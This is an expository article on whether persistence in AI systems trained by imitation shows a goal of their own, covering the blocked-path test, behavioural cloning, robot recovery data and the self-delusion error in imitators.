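# Persistence that AI systems copy from goal-pursuing demonstrators

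## Persistence as evidence of a goal, and how machines learn by imitation

An artificial intelligence system can learn to act by imitation. Its developers record a *demonstrator*, which can be a person or another program, doing a task such as driving or writing code. They then train the system to predict what the demonstrator did next. Demonstrators usually have a goal, and when an attempt fails they try again or try another way. A system that predicts them accurately and carries out its predictions will often keep trying too, even though its training did not score whether attempts succeeded.

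Persistence here means continuing to act towards an end after a failure or an obstacle, either by trying the same thing again or by trying something different. Psychologists and biologists have long treated it as one of the best outward signs that a creature has a goal. Persistence is harder to interpret in an imitator, because the demonstrators' goals may explain it rather than the imitator's own. Persistence explained in this way is called *borrowed persistence*.

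### The blocked path

The American psychologist William James gave the classic statement of the test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line towards what attracts them. If a card covers the poles of the magnet, the filings press against it for ever and never pass round its sides. Romeo, faced with a wall, soon climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely"; with the filings, the path is fixed, and whether they arrive depends on accident. Bubbles and frogs differ in the same way. Air bubbles that rise in an upturned jar of water stay lodged there, while a frog in the same position explores, swims back down and gets out under the rim.

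James took the pursuit of future ends, and the choice of means to reach them, as the criterion for the presence of mind. He reasoned that when conditions change, an intelligent agent changes what it does and still reaches the same end, whereas inanimate matter ends up somewhere else.

The usual test for a goal is to block the route by which a system regularly reaches some end, while leaving at least one other route open. If the system stays pressed against the obstacle, it probably reached the end before only because the route led there. If it finds another way, and does so again when the obstacle changes, the observer has evidence that the end is a goal. The open route gives the system a chance to pass the test, and repeating the test with a different obstacle helps rule out a lucky detour.

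The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell gives a fuller list of signs of a goal in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), a chapter reprinted from a 1945 book. Action normally stops when the goal is reached and usually continues when it is not. If one method fails, the organism tries others, and the end-state varies less than the way of reaching it. Russell's example of varied effort is *Stentor*, a single-celled animal, in a stream of irritating particles. It bends away and, if that brings no relief, reverses the beat of the tiny hairs that drive water towards it. It then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. The order can differ from one occasion to the next.

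Russell's rule about stopping gives the observer a second check: bring about the goal from outside and see whether the effort stops. A beetle struggling on its back stops when someone gives it an object to cling to. A rabbit that has lost blood makes no new red cells if experimenters quickly replace the blood by transfusion.

Repetition alone is weaker evidence of a goal than variation. Russell watched a pair of sparrows build a nest in a roof gutter and rebuild it in the same place several times after it had gone, and remarked that persistence can be quite stereotyped and unintelligent. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts that the philosopher Ernest Nagel used *plasticity* for reaching a goal by different pathways and from different starting points, and *persistence* for staying on course despite disturbance. Persistence in the broader sense used here covers both, but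 a system that only repeats itself has done much less to pass James's test than one that finds a way round an obstacle.

James recognized that even a headless frog could seem to pass the test. If an experimenter puts acid on the frog's right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then cuts off that foot, the frog will often use the left. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a trigger mechanism would only have moved the stump, so the movement must have had a purpose. James quoted their argument to illustrate the criterion but declined to judge whether its conclusion followed. In the next chapter, he compared the defensive movements of a frog with only its spinal cord left to those of a jumping-jack. He noted that an outside observer might be wholly unable to tell automatic acts from willed ones, since both suit the occasion equally well.

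Later critics have added cases of this kind. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, which looks like reaching one end from many starting points. Nagel needed an extra condition to exclude it. Okasha also describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which detours round obstacles so well that it seems to plan its route. Experiments found that it follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) raises the more general objection that every system with outputs fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. An observer therefore needs a further principle for picking out meaningful goals, such as how much describing the system as having a goal helps to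 explain its behaviour.

The psychologist Clark Hull had already derived repeated attempts, new attempts and giving up from a few postulates about learned associations in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (Hull, 1937). Suppose a situation evokes a wrong response strongly and a right one less strongly. The animal makes the wrong response and fails, which weakens that response a little. The animal repeats it as long as it is still the stronger of the two. After enough failures, the wrong response becomes weaker than the right one and the animal switches, though nothing in its surroundings has changed. Each failure also weakens the right response somewhat, and if that goes too far, the animal gives up before trying it. Hull defined striving and goals in these mechanical terms and regarded the derivation as an explanation of them, not as a reason to call striving an illusion.

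Researchers still use the test despite these objections. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and hold that its lower forms need only persistence and plasticity. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) applies the same idea to both living and artificial systems. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, more cautiously separate having a goal from acting as if one had it. In biology, they consider only entities that can maintain themselves in their normal surroundings as candidates for having a goal. The test still seems modestly useful for distinguishing a system that gets round a variety of obstacles from the filings, whose path was fixed. It does not establish what produces the variation in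 the system's behavior, which for a machine depends heavily on how it learned.

### Learning by prediction

The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is *behavioural cloning*. The developers collect a record of situations and actions: what the demonstrator observed at each moment, $o_1, o_2, \dots$, and what the demonstrator did, $a_1, a_2, \dots$. They then train a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action given the observations so far. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$ (in practice the weights of a neural network), training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

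$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Each demonstrated action adds one term to the loss. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the term is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms); at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The term is largest when the demonstrator takes an action to which the policy gave a very low probability. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used this loss in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* to train a system that plays the video game Minecraft.

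A small case shows how persistence gets in. Imagine a large set of recordings in which people find a door locked. Seventy per cent of them go on to try a window, and the other thirty per cent try the door again. If the policy gives the window a probability $p$ and the door the rest, its average loss at this point is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. The best possible imitator therefore tries the window 70 per cent of the time and the door 30 per cent of the time. It never gives up, because nobody in the recordings did, and it changes its means as often as they changed theirs.

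Neither formula has a term for getting into the house, so a recording in which the window turns out to be barred counts exactly as much as one in which it opens. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, contrast the designer's aim with that of cloning. The designer wants the policy to earn a high expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t r_t]$, when it runs, where the reward $r_t$ measures how well the task is going at time $t$. Cloning instead maximises the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, and the learner never receives $r_t$. The designer hopes that if the demonstrators were good at the task, a close copy will be good at it too.

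Training produces a predictor. To make it act, the developers put it in a live situation, have it compute probabilities for the next action, pick an action according to those probabilities, and carry it out. They add the action and the resulting observation to the record, then repeat the cycle. Nothing else is needed to turn prediction into action. But the past actions in the record are now the imitator's own, and it can wrongly treat them as evidence of what a knowledgeable demonstrator knew. This error is called self-delusion.

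A model that predicts the next item of a sequence from all the earlier items is a *sequence model*, and it can act by carrying out its predictions in this way. Language models are the best-known kind. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, developers cut a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and minimise

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

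This is the cloning loss with writers as demonstrators and the next token as the next action, except that pretraining scores every token, not only the actions. In the log of a programmer's work session, the model therefore learns to predict the computer's error messages as well as the programmer's replies to them. Still, a log in which a test fails, the programmer edits the code and the test runs again is a demonstration of persistence. A language model that can issue commands and receive the results as text could continue in the same way.

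Imitation methods also differ in whose actions led to the situations the learner trains on. In *off-policy imitation*, the learner trains only on recorded demonstrations, so every training situation is one the demonstrators met. Ordinary behavioural cloning works this way. Wen and colleagues describe its familiar weakness, which is that small errors compound until the imitator reaches situations the recordings don't cover. In *on-policy imitation*, the learner trains on situations its own actions produced. In the DAgger method, for instance, the learner acts and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation it reached.

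In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes actions followed by more reward more likely. This can work without a demonstrator, but someone has to define the reward, and the system has to obtain some through its own actions before it can learn from it. A beginner may get almost no reward on a hard task, which is one reason developers often train by cloning first and use reinforcement learning afterwards, as Baker and colleagues did. Either method can produce a system that tries a locked door a second time, but reinforcement learning makes the retry likely because retrying led to reward, whereas cloning makes it likely because the demonstrators retried.

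### A test designed for organisms

James's comparison works by elimination. Either a fixed mechanism pushes the thing along its path, in which case a wall should stop it, or the thing is trying to reach something on the other side. Those were reasonable alternatives for Romeo and the frog. Even Hull's mechanical animal made its second attempts because of its own past successes and failures.

James had no reason to consider a system that learns by imitating people who pursue goals. If a wall blocks such a system, it may well look for a gate, then a ladder, then a low place to climb, because people do this at walls and its training rewarded accurate prediction of people. It would then pass the blocked-path test, and it may also pass Russell's check, since people stop once they have what they came for. Its training does not prove that it lacks a goal, because learning to predict people who pursue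 goals might lead it to acquire something like one. But the demonstrators' goals are enough to explain the detour, so an observer who sees only the detour cannot tell whether the system itself wanted to reach the other side or was copying people who did.

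## What an imitator copies from someone who pursues a goal

Borrowed persistence is named for its source, the demonstrators' goals, and it can be as stubborn and as useful as any other persistence. This explanation predicts that if the demonstrators had cared less and given up after two attempts, the same network trained with the same loss would have learned to give up after about two.

An imitator could learn several things from people who struggle with a stuck drawer. The simplest is to repeat an action many times in a row, so the imitator keeps pulling whether or not the drawer has moved. It could instead learn a rule for responding to failure, such as "if the drawer is still closed, pull again", in which case the result of each pull affects what it does next. Or it could infer the people's goal from the situation and act accordingly. It might then pick up a key from the table, although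 nobody used a key on this drawer, because people elsewhere in its training data used keys on things that would not open.

Small changes to the scene would distinguish these possibilities. If the drawer opens at the first pull, an imitator that learned only the run keeps tugging, while one that learned the rule stops. If someone has already emptied the drawer onto the table, an imitator that learned the rule still pulls the drawer, but one that inferred that people wanted the contents has no reason to touch it.

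Robots sometimes copy a sequence of actions without any rule for what to do when one fails. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated tests for robot arms, describes a robot that fails to grasp a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl should go.

### A drawer that sticks

Suppose that each pull opens the drawer with probability 1/4, whatever happened on earlier pulls. Developers record many people who want what is inside, and every one of them pulls until the drawer opens. The probability that a person needs exactly $n$ pulls is

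$$P(N = n) = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{n-1} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The average is four pulls. A person needs five or more when the first four all fail, which happens with probability $(3/4)^4 = 81/256$, or about 32 per cent.

The people in these recordings pulled whenever the drawer was closed, so a clone trained on the recordings has the smallest loss when it does the same with probability 1. At the same drawer, a perfect clone also averages four pulls and needs five or more in about 32 per cent of cases. An observer could not tell the clone from the people by their pull counts alone.

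The match depends on the clone having learned the rule. If it had learned only how long the runs tend to be, it would pick one of the recorded lengths at random, pull that many times and leave. It would still average four pulls, but it would open the drawer only four times in seven, and in three of those four it would keep pulling after the drawer had opened. The other three times, it would leave too early.

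Suppose the drawer is then locked for good. The longest run of pulls in 1,000 recordings is probably somewhere in the twenties, say 26. One policy pulls whenever the drawer is closed. Another does the same until 26 pulls have failed, then walks away. Both give identical probabilities to every action in the recordings, so they have the same loss, and the data provide no reason for training to favour either.

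What the clone does after that depends on what it can observe, how its network extends patterns, and what else was in its training data. If the policy receives only the current camera image, the thirtieth failure looks the same as the third, and it may pull until someone switches it off. The clone in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) worked from single images in this way. A sequence model has the whole history, and 27 failures in a row are new to it. It might carry on pulling, act as people did in other recordings when they gave up or asked for help, or do something senseless. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) reports that a household robot trained on very tidy demonstrations often froze or produced random actions after small deviations from the recorded paths.

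If the drawer had stayed shut, the people in the recordings would eventually have stopped tugging or gone to look for the key, and how soon would have depended on how much they wanted the contents. The recordings don't show when they would have stopped, because the drawer always opened first. A clone that tugs at a locked drawer for an hour has kept going longer than any of its demonstrators did, but this doesn't show that it wants the contents more than they did.

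### The argument and its disputed premises

The case for treating a clone's persistence as borrowed runs as follows:

1. The demonstrators retried because they wanted the result.
2. Cloning reproduces the probabilities with which they acted.
3. The cloning loss never scores the result.
4. So the clone's retrying is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own.

"Weak evidence" has an exact sense here. Write $R$ for the observation that the clone retries and $G$ for the hypothesis that it has a goal of its own. The observation changes the odds of $G$ by the factor

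$$\frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid \text{not } G)}.$$

A good clone of people who always retry will almost always retry too, whether or not it has a goal. Its retrying is therefore very little evidence that it has a goal (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), and anyone who thinks it has one needs other evidence.

Few people would dispute that demonstrators who are free to stop want the result. Robot operators are a slightly less clear case, because they may retry on instruction. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) told operators to respond to an approaching failure by first moving the robot back to a familiar position and then completing the step. Perhaps those operators cared more about following the protocol than about hanging up a shirt. In that case, following the protocol was their own goal, and the argument still holds.

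The claim is true of the loss formula, but critics reply that developers who keep only successful recordings have already selected for results.

A more basic objection is that the distinction drawn in the conclusion does not exist. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score that depends only on a policy and a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. For every level of utility that a policy could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it, and measures how well the best of these predicts the actual policy's choices. A perfect clone, such as the drawer clone, has the same policy as its demonstrators, so it must get the same score. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also scores the policy itself, and adds that a goal-directed policy would probably need to select its actions by their consequences. The drawer clone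 is a counterexample to any strict version of that link, since its rule depends only on whether the drawer is closed. These scores seem useful for predicting what a system will do in the situations where they apply, but they do not show whether it pulls because of what pulling leads to or because people did.

The most testable premise is that cloning reproduces the demonstrators' probabilities. Real clones match those probabilities only roughly, and two projects that cloned Minecraft players show how large the differences can be.

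### Cloning Minecraft players

An AI system trained to imitate people can copy most of the steps toward a goal but stall at one that no demonstrator would leave out. In Minecraft, players gather wood, turn it into planks, make a crafting table from the planks, put the table down, and use it to make tools. Kanervisto and colleagues trained clones of human players for a 2019 competition and came fifth out of 40 entrants. Their clones reliably gathered wood and made crafting tables, but rarely put a table down, even when they needed it for the next tool. Placing a table is very rare in the recordings, which may partly explain the failure. But making a wooden pickaxe was also rare, at about 0.01 per cent of choices in its category, and the clones regularly gave it a probability above 50 per cent when they had the materials. When the team programmed the crafting steps by hand, the scores of three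 trained clones rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent.

In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried cloning on a far larger scale. They collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage. The videos did not record which keys the players had pressed, so the team trained a separate model on 1,962 hours of contractors' play to infer the keypresses, then cloned the inferred actions.

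Gathering a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, or three seconds of play. A policy that chose at random whether to attack at each step would do this with probability $1/2^{60}$, less than one in a quintillion. The cloned model learned to chop down trees from prediction alone, before OpenAI added a reinforcement learning stage. A human player makes the 60 attacks by holding down a mouse button, so the model may have copied no more than a run of repeated actions, even if continuing to hit a tree that has not yet broken might look like determination.

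The model did much worse at the longer task of making a crafting table, averaging 0.19 per hour against 5.44 for OpenAI's contractors. This gap doesn't cleanly measure how faithfully the model copied, because it learned from people who post videos, and the contractors may have played differently. When Baker and colleagues further trained the model to imitate recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before, because the contractors in those recordings were making them.

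### Failures in the recordings

How persistent a clone becomes likewise depends on what its demonstrators did when things went wrong. If the drawer had opened at the first pull in every recording, the clone would have no example of what to do after a failed pull.

Robot datasets often contain few failures or recoveries. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), researchers frequently discard failed attempts. The demonstrations for the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, were even more thoroughly cleaned. If an operator failed at a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step, and the operator tried again. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, the report on the winning entry, explains that the robot tended to stay stuck after closing its gripper on empty air, because the recordings contained almost no examples of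 opening the gripper again. A hand-written rule that opened it raised the score by a factor of 2.2 in a small test on 13 tasks. Recoveries can be scarce even in less thoroughly cleaned data. Hu and colleagues examined one per cent of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68 per cent of the episodes.

Clones of flawless demonstrators sometimes persist after a failure instead of freezing, even though their demonstrators never persisted. *FAR* (2026) reports that robot policies tend to repeat the same mistake after a failure, and Hu and colleagues saw one such clone press two parts together with excessive force until they joined. Clones probably repeat themselves because the scene after a failed attempt often looks much like the scene before it, so they do again what their demonstrators did once. *CCDP* (2025) treats this persistence as a fault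 and makes the robot switch to other actions from the demonstrations after a failure.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *EgoRecovery* whether demonstrations of recovery teach a robot to recover. They used a real robot and four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup, and started each trial after something had already gone wrong. With 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, the robot never recovered, even when they added 300 recordings of people doing the task successfully by hand. When they instead added 50 robot demonstrations of recovery to the original 50, the robot succeeded in 52.5 per cent of trials. The extra robot data may account for some of this, since no comparison used 100 successful robot demonstrations, but a rise from zero suggests that the content of the demonstrations mattered much more than the number. On their own, recordings of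 human hands recovering raised success to only 8.8 per cent, presumably because they did not show how to recover with a gripper.

Hu and colleagues got a similar effect without changing the imitation loss. They trained a two-armed robot on their operators' recoveries, and with five hours of data it hung up a shirt in 78.3 per cent of trials. An earlier system had needed about 89 hours to reach 75 per cent. The drawer example shows why copying retries can help so much. One pull fails 75 per cent of the time, but five in a row all fail only 24 per cent of the time. The robot gets this benefit if each recovery gives it the same chance of success as its first attempt.

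Recovery from more varied failures is harder to learn. Liu and colleagues collected 3,184 demonstrations of recovery from 413 kinds of failure in simulation. Adding them to the training data raised the recovery rate of one policy from 17.8 to 21.2 per cent and of another from 20.8 to 25.4 per cent. Success on the ordinary tasks barely changed. Ge and colleagues tested their robot on failures closely related to the demonstrated ones, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

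Liu and colleagues also separated failures that a robot can fix by repeating the action from failures that need something else first. On the largest group of tasks, the best of six policies trained without the added recovery data recovered 39.4 per cent of the time when a repeat was enough. None of the six ever recovered when an object disturbed by the failure blocked the task. Even after training on recoveries, one policy reached straight for a wine bottle and knocked against the bowl that blocked its way. These robots behave more like William James's iron filings, which press against an obstacle, than like his Romeo, who finds a way around it.

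The best evidence that a clone can do more than copy its demonstrators' retries comes from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), by the team that won the 2025 contest. The team trained a single policy on 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks, with no examples of recovery. Its earlier single-task policies had not tried to recover, and a policy trained on 50 tasks had made tentative attempts. The new policy tried more often and with less hesitation, and sometimes used the other arm or changed the order of its actions after a mistake. The team calls this "goal-directed behavior" learned from demonstrations alone.

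That description may be premature. Larchenko and colleagues give no count of these recoveries, and they say elsewhere that the demonstrations contain "almost no" recoveries, which leaves room for a few. People doing a hundred household tasks also open a gripper or use either arm many times, so the policy could have assembled its recoveries from actions that people had used for other purposes. The demonstrators' goals would still explain those actions. But the demonstrators' retries are no longer enough to explain the robot's, and a policy that switches arms when one fails comes closer to adapting its behavior to a goal than one that only pulls again.

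## How an imitator mistakes its own actions for evidence

Demonstrators often act on *hidden context*, which is information that guides them but is missing from the recording. Suppose some of the people at the stuck drawer knew that it was only stiff and kept pulling, while others knew that it was locked and went for the key. The camera recorded only their actions, but a viewer can still infer something about what they knew, since a person who starts pulling probably knows that the drawer isn't locked.

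When a person pulls on a stuck drawer instead of fetching the key, a good imitator learns to infer that the person knew it was only stiff, because this helps predict what the person will do next. But when the imitator itself acts, it doesn't know whether the drawer is locked, so it pulls or fetches the key more or less by chance. If it happens to pull, that pull enters its record, and from then on it predicts the actions of someone who knew the drawer was only stiff.

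*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, explains how an imitator can mistake its own actions for evidence, an error it calls self-delusion. Ortega and Braun first pointed out the error in 2010. It can make an imitator persist where its demonstrators never did.

### The prize and the frog

The smallest example is a game with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. Here $\theta$ is the number of the box with the prize, $a$ is the box the player opens, and $o$ is what the player finds. An expert learns $\theta$ before choosing and always opens the box with the prize. The recordings of the expert's games contain $a$ and $o$ but not $\theta$.

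A model trained on these recordings learns that experts open each box half the time and always find the prize. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts, with certainty, that the prize is inside. As long as the model only watches, no predictor with the same information could do better.

When the model plays, it picks a box at random because experts open each box equally often. If it picks box 1, it then predicts what comes next in a record in which someone has opened box 1, and it again predicts the prize with certainty. The true probability is 1/2. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2.

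The correct calculation distinguishes *conditioning* on an action from *intervening*. Conditioning treats the action as an observation, which gives evidence about its causes as well as its effects. An intervention, written $do(a)$, sets the action from outside its usual causes, so it gives evidence only about its effects. For example, a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, unless someone pushed the needle down by hand.

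After an action and its result, Bayes' rule gives two different beliefs about the hidden context, depending on how the imitator treats the action:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so one gets probabilities by scaling the values for all possible $\theta$ to add up to 1. The two beliefs differ only by the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would take this action if $\theta$ were true. This factor belongs in the calculation when an expert acted, but not when the imitator did, because the imitator chose without knowing $\theta$.

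In the game, the second formula gives the right answers. Opening box 1 leaves the chance of a prize at 1/2, and if a frog appears, all the probability moves to box 2. The first formula fails if a frog appears, because no expert ever found one. It gives zero for both boxes, and these can't be scaled to add up to 1. A real network would still make some prediction, but nothing in its training determined what it should be.

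### Five slot machines

The frog reveals the mistake at once, but when results are noisy, the mistake can survive a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed bandit, a standard problem modelled on a row of slot machines. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25 each. The expert knows which arm is best but chooses it with probability only 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator does not know this, so it starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best one.

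Say the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. That result has probability 0.25 if arm 3 is the best arm and 0.75 if it isn't. Treating the pull as an intervention gives

$$P(\theta = 3 \mid do(a = 3), o = 0) = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.077.$$

The deluded imitator also multiplies each term by the probability that an expert would have pulled arm 3:

$$P(\theta = 3 \mid a = 3, o = 0) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33.$$

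An imitator that treats its own pulls as an expert's becomes more confident in an arm after the arm fails. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a failure is only three times as likely if it is not. Each unrewarded pull therefore doubles the arm's odds of being the best relative to any other arm. After four failures in a row, the imitator gives the arm a 0.80 probability of being the best, when the correct probability is about 0.003.

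A rewarded pull multiplies the odds by 18, and even an unrewarded pull strengthens the case for the arm pulled. Only pulls of other arms can reduce its lead, and the imitator pulls those less often as it grows more confident.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls with each treatment. The table shows one run from each treatment. Arm 1 is the best arm in both runs, and a 1 in the last column marks a reward.

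| Treatment of past actions | Arms pulled | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 10000 00100 00100 01010 |
| Intervening | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 00011 10001 11011 11101 |

The deluded imitator got a lucky reward from arm 3, tried arm 4 once, then pulled arm 3 eighteen times in a row and never tried arm 1. Arm 3 gave a reward on five of its nineteen pulls. Calculated correctly, the odds are almost 20,000 to 1 against arm 3 compared with an untried arm, but the deluded calculation puts them at about 31 billion to 1 in arm 3's favour.

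The other imitator first tried the best arm and failed, then tried arms 4 and 3 before going back. It collected twelve rewards, while the deluded imitator collected five. Of the other two deluded runs, one settled mostly on arm 2 and one found arm 1. Both of the other correct runs ended mostly on arm 1. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but are far too few to estimate how often it does damage.

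The imitator did not directly copy the determination an observer might see in its eighteen pulls, since the expert would have pulled arm 3 only about twice in twenty rounds. The demonstrators' goals still explain the behavior indirectly. The experts wanted rewards and knew where to find them, so their choice of an arm was strong evidence that the arm was good. The imitator treated its own choices as the same kind of evidence.

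### How the correct imitator explores

An imitator that treats its past actions as interventions chooses its next action with probability

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(a_{t+1} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}).$$

Here $a_{1:t}$ and $o_{1:t}$ are all the actions and results so far, and the expert's choice depends only on $\theta$, as it does in the bandit. To act on this formula, the imitator can pick a value of $\theta$ at random according to its current belief, then do what an expert would do if that value were true. It then updates its belief based on the result and repeats.

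This procedure is *Thompson sampling*, a well-known way to balance trying out options against using what already seems to work. The imitator pulls each arm roughly in proportion to its chance of being the best arm. After the first failure on arm 3, this imitator's probability of pulling it again falls from 0.20 to 0.14, while the deluded imitator's rises to 0.27.

The experts in the recordings knew the best arm from the start, so they never needed to explore. The correct imitator therefore varies its actions in a way that no demonstrator did, although nobody trained it to seek rewards. Ortega and colleagues report that under broad conditions its behaviour converges on the expert's, including the expert's lapses. Even once it is sure of the best arm, it pulls that arm only 60 per cent of the time. An agent trying to win as much as possible would pull only that arm.

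### Why more data does not help

A larger network and more recordings usually make a predictor more accurate, which here brings the model closer to the deluded answer. The cloning loss is smallest when the model gives the true probability of the expert's next action, given the recorded actions and results. An expert chose the earlier actions in the recordings, so those actions carried information about $\theta$, and the deluded formula is correct to use them as evidence when predicting what the expert did next.

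Even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and results would not solve the problem. If the imitator chooses arm 2 where the recorded expert chose arm 4, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording in which an expert did choose arm 2 can't replace it, because that expert probably faced a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues avoid this problem with on-policy imitation, using an expert who knows $\theta$.

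Self-delusion is easy to confuse with *exposure bias*, language model researchers' term for the compounding of small errors. Both arise when a model continues from its own output. A better predictor would have less exposure bias, but self-delusion affects even a perfect one. *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu's philosophical study of the theory, separates the two and argues that training on human feedback reduces exposure bias without addressing the hidden context.

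Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) make the same point about scale in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using the example of a stock trader who has private information. A model that imitates the trader buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. Unlike Esanu, they argue that further training can remove the error, as long as the model trains on the results of its own actions.

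According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), several imitation learning methods that followed Ortega and colleagues assume that the expert knows all of the hidden context and that this context stays fixed throughout a task, as the best arm does in the bandit. The 2026 work allows for context that changes during a task and that the expert only partly knows.

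### When the error is harmless

Self-delusion can occur only when there is hidden context, meaning something the demonstrators knew that the imitator cannot see. Without it, $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the same for every value of $\theta$ and cancels out of the first formula, so conditioning and intervening give the same belief. This was the case in the original drawer example, where everyone pulled simply because the drawer was closed.

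The error also does little harm when observations soon reveal the hidden context. Suppose the best arm paid out 95 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. A failure would then be nineteen times as likely on a wrong arm as on the best one, which outweighs the factor of six from the expert's habits. After one failure, the deluded imitator's belief in arm 3 would fall from 0.20 to 0.07. The correct value is 0.01, so the imitator still learns too slowly, but its belief moves in the right direction. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

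When the hidden context is the demonstrator's identity, the imitator can be too quick to abandon a good plan. Douglas and colleagues describe a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, and any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random, and developers ask the trained model to act like the players who won. Only a third of those winners started with a diamond, so the model starts with one a third of the time. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would play two more, as every such winner did, and be certain to win. The model treats an opening diamond as the move of a random player who will probably spoil the sequence later, even though the model itself would make the later moves.

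### Is this a choice between decision theories?

Some readers have connected self-delusion to the philosophical dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, an online essay, considers a system that runs each possible action through a predictive model and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. It classifies this system as an evidential decision theorist and links that to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. According to the essay, the training method of Ortega and colleagues could produce a causal decision theorist instead.

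A commenter on the essay disputes this, describing the problem as a shift between training and use. The model learned from people whose actions matched the hidden fact, then acts in a setting where they need not match. If one assumes that the action and the hidden fact are now independent and changes nothing else, ordinary conditioning gives the same answer as $do(a)$. The commenter compares the deluded imitator to a person who notices that sick people go to the doctor and stays at home to gain evidence of being healthy. A careful evidential reasoner would see that staying at home for that reason is no evidence of health.

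The objection seems right about the prize-or-frog game, where both theories, applied carefully, give a 1/2 chance of a prize. But it doesn't make the imitator easier to train, because under either theory someone has to supply the probability of finding a frog after opening the wrong box, and the recordings contain no such case. The commenter also doubts that self-delusion explains hallucination and asks for more evidence.

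### Language models that build on their own guesses

When someone writes that Maxwell wrote a research paper, they have usually looked at the paper. A language model that learns from such text can reasonably treat the statement as evidence that Maxwell is the author. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has to name the author without knowing who it is and picks "Maxwell" at random. Once the name is in the text, the model treats it as evidence too and continues as an informed writer would, perhaps with details of Maxwell's other work.

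Ortega and colleagues put this in the same terms as the box game. Suppose a person supplies the first word $x_1$, the model generates the second, $x_2$, and the person supplies the third, $x_3$. If $\theta$ stands for whatever the human writers knew, the correct belief before the fourth word is

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x_1 \mid \theta)\, P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2, \theta).$$

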